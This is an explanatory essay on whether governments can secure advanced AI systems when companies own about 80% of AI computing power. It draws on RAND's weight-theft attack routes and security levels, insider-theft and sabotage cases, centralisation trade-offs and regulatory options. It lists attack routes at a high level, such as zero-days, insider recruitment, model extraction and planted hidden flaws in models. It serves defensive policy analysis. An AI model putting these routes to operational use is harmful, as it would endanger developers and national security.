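# Can national AI programmes secure their systems when private companies hold far more computing power?

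## What has to be protected, and from whom

A national AI programme is an effort that a state funds or directs to build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One example is the Genesis Mission in the United States, which the Department of Energy (2025) leads and announced in November 2025 as a way to speed up American science and strengthen national security. Systems of this kind attract thieves and saboteurs, some of them working for foreign states. Governments can use tax revenue, criminal law and intelligence services to help keep them out, but private companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so it is unclear how far a government can protect advanced AI, whether its own or a company's.

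The private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That is surprising if you consider only money. The US government spent $6.8 trillion in the first eleven months of fiscal year 2026, or about $20 billion a day, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, at $7 billion, which is roughly eight hours of federal spending. This comparison overstates what the government could spend on computing, since pensions, health care, defence and interest take most of its budget.

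Owning fewer machines does not make each one harder to guard, and a small cluster may well be easier to guard than a large one. Having less computing power matters for security if the models most worth stealing, and the people who know how to run them, are outside the national programme.

### What a cluster does

An AI cluster is thousands of AI chips, or accelerators, joined by a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. According to Pilz and colleagues, Colossus had 200,000 of these chips in early 2025 and needed 300 megawatts of power, about as much as 250,000 households use.

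Clusters are mainly used for training and serving models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how models are trained. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data, then feed it to a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which an algorithm adjusts slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model with further training on chosen examples and feedback on its answers. Because chips fail during long runs, engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, from which they can restart.

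Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. The model's weights have to be in the memory of the chips that run it, and those chips usually take requests from the internet. A company could keep a finished model offline, but then it could not sell access to it.

### What there is to steal or break

Security writers worry most about the weights. RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, focuses its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because they are the product of all the data, computing time and developers' methods that went into the model. The report cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Running a model like that cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture,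 its structure before training, but might be able to infer that from the weights. A checkpoint saved late in training is presumably worth nearly as much as the finished file, and engineers may keep many of them.

Code and research findings also need protection. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends RAND's earlier framework, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one working model at once, a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains from then on, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. Techniques are also much harder to protect. A frontier model's weights fill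 terabytes, so network monitoring has some chance of detecting their theft, whereas an engineer can reveal an important idea in conversation.

Training data matters more to a saboteur than to a thief. A saboteur can plant examples that teach the model something harmful, while a thief has less to gain because developers scrape much of the data from public sources or buy it from dealers who also sell to others.

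The last asset to protect is the running facility, which is also the easiest to overlook. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's cloud data centres, in attacks that encryption could not have prevented. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the attacks forced the facilities offline and interrupted banking and payments.

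### Theft and sabotage

Theft here means copying weights, code or findings without permission. In January 2026, for example, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for the benefit of China (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Prosecutors said he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents while working at Google (SecureWorld, *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China*, 2026). Google still had the originals, which is one reason theft of information can go unnoticed for so long.

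Sabotage means damaging or secretly altering a model, a training run or the facility. In one small alleged case, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), claiming that the intern had tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July 2024 out of anger over how the team allocated resources. ByteDance says the tampering disrupted one research project but did not affect its official projects, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The intern denied it and blamed another intern, Marketing-Interactive reported.

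Both cases involve insiders rather than outside hackers. Ding had authorised access, and so, if ByteDance is right, did its intern. But the defences against the two harms only partly overlap. Limiting how much data can leave a building makes weights harder to steal but doesn't stop an insider from corrupting a training run.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND's 2024 report supplied the vocabulary that most later work on the subject uses. It lists 38 routes ("attack vectors") by which someone might get at a model's weights, in nine groups:

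- running unauthorised code, for instance through a software flaw that the maker does not know about (a "zero-day")
- using stolen or guessed passwords and other credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- going round that system, for instance by finding a forgotten and less well guarded copy of the weights
- attacks peculiar to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
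- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or reading the signals that equipment gives off
- physical entry, from a planted USB device up to military takeover
- tampering with suppliers' hardware, software or services
- working on people, through bribes, extortion or a spy who applies for a job

RAND then sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each class has a corresponding security level, from SL1 to SL5.

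| Attacker class | Resources behind one operation | Typical examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart them |
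| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's legal cover and wiretaps | Many state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

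The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that each of the most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether a cluster needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how much a foreign government wants what is in it.

Most of the case for government help rests on the attacker in the bottom row. Its thousand people include hackers, spies and specialists in physical break-ins, with skills years ahead of anything publicly known. Its $1 billion budget is a seventh of what Colossus's hardware cost. That figure understates the attacker's means, because a state that already has a stock of software flaws and tapped cables can reuse them in each new operation at little extra cost.

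The wording for SL5 is also weaker than for the other levels. RAND says that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that someone could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet build an SL5 system and that doing so would probably require help from "the national security community". At the time, AI companies had not fully carried out even the measures that RAND called urgent. Engineers have since drafted a design standard for SL5.

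RAND also limited the framework to theft of weights, leaving out sabotage, poisoned training data and attacks that only shut a system down. A cluster could in principle meet RAND's definition of SL5 and still be open to someone who wants to spoil a training run, although many of the same guards and checks would hinder that person.

### How RAND reached its judgements

The authors interviewed 32 experts, including six government national security staff, six prominent figures from the security industry and fourteen senior employees of leading AI companies. They asked how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed by each route, then circulated draft answers for comment and held workshops to debate them. Each combination of attacker class and route has a score from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). The scores assume that the target is an average technology company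 with ordinary defences, and count as success any useful step towards stealing the weights, even one that falls well short of taking them.

Tricking staff into giving up access scores 3 even for an amateur and 5 from OC3 upwards. Placing a spy among the job applicants scores 1 for everyone below OC4, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Breaking digitally into a network with no outside connection scores 2 for an ordinary state operation and 4 for a top-priority one, so isolating a network helps a great deal but is not enough. Each defence was first assigned to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks. The lists were then adjusted with the experts. SL3 ended up with two independent layers of security, SL4 with four and SL5 with eight.

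These scores are what RAND calls a rough centre of the opinions it heard, not measurements, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The list of routes is better supported, because RAND looked for a real attack behind each one and found one for the vast majority. Experts also largely agreed about weaker attackers and about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the strongest attackers and the higher security levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would hold off everybody, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. No public evidence settles the matter, since states rarely reveal their best operations and victims often take years to find them. For the same reason, RAND suspected that its scores were, if anything, too low.

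The scores are also from 2024. RAND marked some routes as likely to change very fast, including social engineering and all the attacks specific to AI. It did not mark finding new software flaws this way, and an amateur scored 1 there. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in their cyber operations, so the lower rows of the table may well describe weaker attackers than today's.

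RAND's follow-up on research findings drew on 20 experts and identified 44 routes by which findings could get out. The experts worried most about people: staff who talk too freely, former employees, and spies who get them to talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that the two highest levels of protection for findings might also need government support. They also concluded that measures such as vetting staff to government standards and restricting researchers' travel would change how a laboratory works.

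### Three arrangements under one name

"National AI programme" can refer to three different arrangements. A state may own the cluster and run it in its own laboratory, as the United States did with Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, Summit had the highest power capacity of any AI supercomputer in January 2019. A state may instead provide a public site and share the work with companies, which supply or operate the machines. Or it may leave the cluster in private hands and help protect it, for example by sharing intelligence about attackers, vetting staff, or funding better defences.

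The attacker is the same in each case, but control over the defences differs. In its own laboratory, a government can decide who enters the building, which suppliers to trust and how much convenience researchers must give up. On a shared site, company engineers may hold the administrator accounts while public employees control entry, and someone has to decide who is responsible for a breach. At a private cluster, the government can offer help or impose rules, but the company runs the network day to day. Of the three approaches, only helping private owners reaches most of the world's AI computing power where it already is.

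The Genesis Mission's platform will combine computers at the national laboratories with "secure cloud-based AI computing environments", according to ANS's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025). Such cloud environments commonly run on companies' machines. The Secretary of Energy must ensure that the whole platform meets its security requirements, according to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee. The Secretary may therefore be responsible for hardware in buildings that the department does not own.

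## The argument that governments should secure AI systems

People who want governments to take on that responsibility usually argue along these lines:

1. The most capable states will try to steal or sabotage the most advanced AI systems.
2. A company that fails to stop them bears only part of the harm, so it spends less on security than the public would want.
3. Some of the defences needed against such states exist only in government: security clearances, counterintelligence (finding and disrupting foreign spies), classified information about attackers, and legal powers such as the threat of prison.
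4. Therefore the state should protect advanced AI systems itself or require their owners to do it.

The first three statements are empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be wrong. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement, that the state has a duty to prevent this kind of harm, and on another empirical claim, that governments can supply these defences well enough and cheaply enough to leave the public better off. Supporters often leave out this last claim, and most objections to the argument are objections to it.

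### Will states try?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024, in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency once governments see how much military power it could bring. They would spend billions of dollars and assign thousands of people to getting into American laboratories, which would put the operation in RAND's highest class, OC5. The chapter lists past attacks on other targets by hackers, most of them working for states, including a break-in at an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection and the copying of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

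That is good evidence of what states can do, but weaker evidence of how hard they will go after AI. Linwei Ding's conviction shows that people do steal AI secrets for China's benefit. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers and AI company staff, for the Gladstone AI report *America's Superintelligence Project*. They went much further, concluding that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Insiders had told them that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The public cases they cite include phishing emails to OpenAI employees, Ding's theft and a stolen Microsoft encryption key, but none of these was a theft of a leading model's weights. The insiders may well be right, but outsiders cannot check what they said.

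Even Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts, because its leaders did not yet take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. AGI usually means AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. An all-out campaign against AI companies is still a forecast, although ordinary espionage against them is documented. The forecast becomes more plausible as AI systems become more useful to armies and spies.

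### Why a company might spend too little

Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security measure costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $300 million, the measure saves it $6 million a year on average, and a company that considers only its own losses will not buy it. If the same theft would cost the country $3 billion, the measure is worth $60 million a year to the country, six times its price.

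Sabotage can widen the gap further. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a company's model for use in a future war. The flaw would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it.

Competition also discourages companies from improving their security. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a security measure that slows research by 10%. A company that adopted it alone would fall behind its rivals, but the country would benefit if every company adopted it. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably expected at most a minor penalty for bad security, but would lose their chance at power and glory if better security made them fall behind. The researcher admitted that this was a guess.

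Companies have some reason to protect what they sell, and several have published security plans. Private firms can also keep secrets when they want to. Aschenbrenner mentions quantitative trading firms, whose staff could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation but rarely do. This still fits the theory, because a trading firm bears nearly all of the loss when its methods get out. It also has to protect itself mainly from rival traders rather than spy agencies.

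To gauge the shortfall, Nevo looked at what companies had promised by 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection, enough to stop most individual professional hackers, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's plan for similarly dangerous models named no concrete security measures. Companies may do more or less than they promise, but neither plan looks like preparation for a top-priority operation by a foreign state.

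### What only a government has

RAND followed its work on model weights with a study of how the US government could get AI companies to improve their security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) argue that the most useful things a government can offer are intelligence about attackers, help with vetting staff, and red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Some government red teams can use classified reports to copy the methods of Russian or Chinese hackers. They also have more time than commercial testers, whose tests typically last two or three months. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once spent eight months testing the defences of a single federal agency.

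Governments also have technology they keep to themselves. According to Nevo, the United States has declined to share some of its methods for preventing hardware tampering. A government can also hunt foreign spies and disrupt their operations, which a company has no legal authority to do. Every experienced operator whom Harris and Harris consulted thought that walls and encryption would not be enough and that a team would have to take these measures too.

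Other supposed government advantages are less clear. Harris and Harris want government involvement, but they consider the official clearance process far too slow and say a well-chosen private firm can do a better background check in much less time. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government sends companies too many technical details they could find themselves, and too little analysis to help executives decide what to defend against. Companies also complained about having to deal with too many agencies.

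Expertise can also move between government and the private sector. In November 2024 Harris and Harris toured an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers, who described an attack costing under $30,000 that could put the $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. Fixing the weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Harris and Harris knew of no widely cited security assessment that had mentioned this attack. The soldiers had learned to spot such weaknesses while working for the government, but they had since left, and any company could have hired them. The claim that some defences exist only in government is therefore weaker for skills than for legal powers, classified information and offensive operations.

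### What the proposals ask for

Writers who accept most of these premises propose different measures. Aschenbrenner wants companies to adopt ordinary good security practice at once, which they could do alone, and then to work with the government on isolated data centres guarded like military bases. His case for government involvement relies partly on an unnamed security expert, who thought China could probably still steal the model weights after an all-out private effort if that were its first priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could push the probability below 10%. This is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with RAND's doubts about whether anyone could reach SL5 alone.

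The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission, which advises the US Congress, was mainly concerned with speed and wanted a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Despite the name, the first step it lists is long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, which could leave most of the machines privately owned. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), also takes the Manhattan Project as a model for government "moonshot" programmes. Neither recommendation is mainly about security, although people often cite the commission's in security debates.

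Harris and Harris describe a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, including some inside government, did not think the government could run such a project well from day to day, because AI research moves too fast. Companies would therefore do the research, while the state supervised the work and oversaw its security. The scale of private spending is another reason for a partnership. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Private investors would keep paying to make AI more capable, in return for some of the profits. The state would pay for security, control of the AI itself and oversight of the people in charge, which investors neglect.

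Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national effort, led from the White House, to make SL5 possible. Agencies would work on hardware, software, staff vetting and facilities, and the National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would first build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not do large-scale training. Full-size SL5 data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and operate them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories.

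Nevo mainly wants the proposal to provide "optionality", meaning that the tools would be ready before anyone has to use them. Preparing too early would waste some money, but a country that prepared too late might have a dangerous model and nowhere safe to keep it. The proposal is easier to accept for people who doubt that AGI is close, because it does not require companies to slow down now.

### Objections to a central project

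Aschenbrenner admits that governments lose secrets too, but argues that only they have the experience and powers needed to protect national defence secrets. His argument has some merit, since the stolen clearance files came from a personnel office, and a state may guard its weapons designs far better than its staff records. But a national AI programme would need that stronger protection. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but warns that a central project with poor security could damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

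Another worry is that one large project gives attackers one obvious target. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its electricity use would make it impossible to hide. Splitting it between distant sites would not help much either, since intelligence specialists considered the cables between the sites too exposed.

Centralising AI development in a single national project could reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk from sabotage. Suppose that five companies hold models of about equal value, and that each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If these chances are independent, a thief has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of getting at least one of the models, so a single project would reduce the risk of theft as long as its own risk was below 67%. If each company instead has a 20% chance of a crippling attack, the chance that all five suffer one is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%,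 whereas a single project with the same defences would face the full 20%. These figures are illustrative, because real companies share suppliers, so their risks are not independent, and a national project would attract stronger attackers than any one company does. Sabotage can also make theft easier. Harris and Harris point out that if an attack disables a well-protected data centre during a race, the project has to stop or move its work somewhere that thieves can enter more easily.

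Centralising also concentrates power. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that secret, militarised development would give a few people control of a very powerful technology and destroy public trust. Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Matt Chessen is a former diplomat. Harris and Harris also worry that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. They reply that a private company that built such a system would have the same problem, with fewer elected officials overseeing it.

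Hastings-Woodhouse suggests remedies including a board with legal authority from Congress to block the training of new models, and a protected channel for technical staff who disagree with their managers. These would help, but good oversight requires more people to know what the project is doing, which makes it harder to protect from spies. Nobody in this debate has worked out how to resolve this conflict.

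Secrecy may also slow research. Aschenbrenner replies that the United States would do better to move at 90% of full speed and keep its whole lead than to lose all of it to spies. This comparison assumes that security is perfect and that everything leaks without it. In general, if security slows research by a share *s* and reduces the leaked share of the advantage from *f* to *g*, it is worthwhile when (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*) is greater than 1 − *f*. In Aschenbrenner's case, the two sides are 0.9 and 0. But if 30% of the advantage leaks now and strict rules would reduce this only to 25%, the same 10% slowdown gives 0.675 against 0.70, and the rules do more harm than good. Whether security is worthwhile therefore depends on how much is leaking and how much of it the rules would stop, and there are no good public figures for either.

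Chessen and Martell think that much of the knowledge has already spread too widely to contain. They add that AI is a general technology, useful in thousands of jobs, whereas the Manhattan Project had to produce one weapon. A country that keeps its best AI secret might invent it first but lose most of the benefit. They would prefer something like the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian and spread skills through the economy.

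A company can guard a model's weights and still sell its answers, though, and Chessen and Martell themselves want the state to help protect expensive models from theft. The main difficulty is cost, because if Aschenbrenner is right that the clusters that serve customers need the same protection as those that train models, a company would have to extend military-grade security to its whole business. Protecting only the few most dangerous models this way would cost much less.

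### Rules without ownership

A government can do a lot to secure AI systems without owning the computers they run on. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that a company cannot be expected to hold off a foreign intelligence service alone, but that a full Manhattan-style project may not be necessary. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, would leave low-risk models alone. For the riskiest models, he would require government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances, treat the models themselves as state secrets, and have the government pay part of the cost.

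Would companies obey such rules? Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security in other industries. Their examples suggest that voluntary promises and self-assessment do not work very well:

- **Electricity.** Utilities set up a voluntary reliability scheme after a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people. Some companies did not fully follow it, and after an even larger blackout in 2003 Congress made the standards mandatory.
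- **Health care.** The health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves. When it began to audit a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records.
- **Defence contracting.** The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some did not even use multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an independent assessment.

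Government rules also had problems. The number of investigators enforcing the health rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years, and in 2023 the legal authority for the whole chemical programme expired. Nuclear power has a stronger system because operators need a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or take away.

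From these cases and 17 interviews, Mitch and colleagues drew up four options for AI and rated them:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that sets security standards for developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Security approval as a condition of selling AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
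| Self-regulation, with government help in areas such as intelligence and testing | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the RAND team's judgement. Few of their interviewees currently worked at AI companies, and some government experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration in early 2025. More importantly, the team had too little public data to tell which existing regimes had produced the best security. They could see whether companies followed the rules, but a skilled spy can still steal secrets from a company that follows all of them.

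An AI regulator could deal closely with each company that builds the most advanced models, because there are very few of them. But it would have to start with incomplete standards. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of the measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with existing government and industry standards, and found no detailed standard for several important ones. These included confidential computing, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated while a machine works on it. Without a detailed standard, an inspector would struggle to check whether a company has done this properly.

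### The Manhattan Project as a test

The Manhattan Project, which many people invoke in this debate, failed to keep the atomic bomb's design from the Soviet Union. The US Army took charge of the project in 1942, and the failure came despite nearly every advantage that supporters of a national AI programme hope for: remote sites, armed guards, background checks, mail censorship, wartime laws, and a rule that workers should know only what their own jobs required.

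At least three people at the Los Alamos laboratory passed secrets to Soviet agents. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with a British team. The Americans accepted him on Britain's assurance that he was reliable. Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in detail. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also supplied information. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely copied the American design. American codebreakers had by then begun to decipher wartime Soviet messages. The deciphered messages led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950.

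This is evidence that government ownership is not enough to stop a top-priority operation by another state. Isolation and vetting did not stop people who already had access and wanted to help the other side. There was no private bomb project for comparison, so this does not show that one would have done better. As far as anyone knows, the same security kept Germany from learning much. Catching Fuchs also required codebreaking, which only a government could do at the time, though he was caught too late to protect the design.

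The comparison with the Manhattan Project also fits stolen ideas better than stolen weights. Fuchs saved Soviet scientists perhaps a year or two, by common estimates, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Stolen weights are ready to run, so a national AI programme with the same security record might lose much more from a single leak.

Aschenbrenner cites a more encouraging example from the same period. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and decided that it would not work. With no published result to correct the error, German scientists turned to heavy water, which was a dead end for their bomb effort. Aschenbrenner calls this decisive, which is probably too strong, because Germany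 also put far less money and industry into the bomb than the United States did. The episode is decent evidence that secrecy can matter, but it doesn't support government ownership, because Fermi and Szilard were university scientists who censored themselves almost two years before the Army took over.

Contractors ran parts of the Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Nevo proposes a similar arrangement, as do Harris and Harris.

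### Own, require or assist

The conclusion that "the state should secure AI" can mean that the state should own the systems, require companies to protect them, or help companies that ask for it. Each version requires different premises.

The argument for government assistance requires the fewest assumptions. If foreign states are trying to break into companies' AI systems, and the government knows things about those states that the companies do not, it makes sense to share some of that knowledge whether or not companies spend enough on security. Even critics of a Manhattan-style project can agree to this. But assistance alone does little if the main problem is that companies do not want to pay for security, because a company can read a classified warning and still decide that the fix would take too long.

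Requirements address that problem directly, because a rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of being careful. They need a regulator with technical expertise and enough inspectors, and the health and chemical programmes show how a government can neglect both. Requirements also cannot give a company the intelligence or legal powers it lacks, so for SL5 a state would probably have to combine requirements with assistance, as Arnold suggests.

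Government ownership needs the strongest premises, because its supporters have to show that companies would fail even with strict rules and generous help, and that the government would do better. They also need a way to bring it about. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets a president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of essential materials and services. A president might be able to use it to bring almost all the needed chips into one project without formally nationalising any company, although lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice. There was little sign of such a plan in January 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named three AI priorities to a House committee. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists them as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance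 and exporting American technology.

The three can also overlap. Under Nevo's plan, the state would own a secure building, but a company might own the model inside it. If governments protect their own networks badly, that would count heavily against letting them run such a building, less against letting them write rules for others, and least against having them share intelligence with companies. Companies would then have good reason, though, to be careful about what they tell the government in return.

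## How much more computing power companies hold

Companies held 80% of AI computing power in 2025, four times as much as all other owners combined. From 2019 to 2025, the combined capacity of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, compared with 1.8 for public clusters, according to Epoch AI.

### Where the 80% comes from

These figures come from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", used an OpenAI model to extract the names of possible machines from more than 20,000 websites, and checked the candidates by hand. They included a machine if it had AI chips on a single campus and, when it opened, at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading machine. They classed it as private if a company owned it and as public if a government body or university did. Machines with owners from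 both sectors counted as mixed, as did private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government. In early 2025, about 80% of the computing power in the dataset was private, about 15% was public and the rest was mixed.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, including almost half of Meta's chips but none of Apple's. A single newly discovered machine could visibly change the shares. The gaps most likely make the private share look too small, because governments usually announce their machines and companies often don't. If the search had found twice as large a share of public capacity as of private capacity, the true ratio of private to public would be 160 to 15, not 80 to 15.

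Secret government machines would raise the public share of computing power. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, noted in July 2025 that American defence and intelligence agencies may have systems unknown to outsiders. The only one it could identify had 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips and belonged to MITRE, a non-profit organisation. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). To raise the public share by one percentage point, an agency would have to hide about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That is a machine the size of Colossus in early 2025, and its power supply would be hard to conceal. Agencies could plausibly hide several smaller clusters, which might hold very sensitive models, but these would hardly change the shares.

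### Newer figures

The dataset is still online as Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, but the group has marked it as deprecated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a replacement built from satellite images and permits. In September 2026, the replacement covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power.

Epoch AI now uses sales to estimate who owns the chips. Its *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among the big cloud companies using analysts' figures. Epoch AI found by this method that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

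This gives only an upper limit on the public share. The remaining 29% includes every government and university, along with xAI, smaller cloud companies and almost all of China's technology firms. The public share must therefore be well below 29%, which fits the older estimate of 15%. The sales data leave out chips smuggled into China, and the Chinese category includes companies of every kind, so it doesn't show how much the Chinese state owns.

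OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimates of the computing power each laboratory used in December 2025 are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI, now part of SpaceX. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Even so, the five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest is used for work such as choosing adverts and videos, which few spies would take great risks to steal.

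### If the growth rates continued

If private capacity grows by a factor of 2.7 a year and public capacity by 1.8, the ratio of private to public capacity grows by a factor of 2.7/1.8 = 1.5 a year. A ratio of 4 to 1 would become 6 to 1 after one year and 9 to 1 after two, leaving the public sector with a tenth of the total.

This calculation is not a forecast, and it probably overstates slightly how fast the ratio grows. In 2019 the public sector had about 60% of the total and companies had 40%. If the ratio of company to public computing power had grown by a factor of 1.5 a year, it would have reached 7.6 to 1 by 2025, but the measured shares of 80% and 15% give only 5.3 to 1. The ratio therefore grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which would turn 4 to 1 into roughly 8 to 1 after two years. At either rate, a government would have to expand its computing power as fast as companies do just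 to hold its share. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 alone.

The gap is similar between the largest single machines. In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the computing power of Colossus. The record for computing power at one site has since doubled every seven months.

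### The size of national programmes

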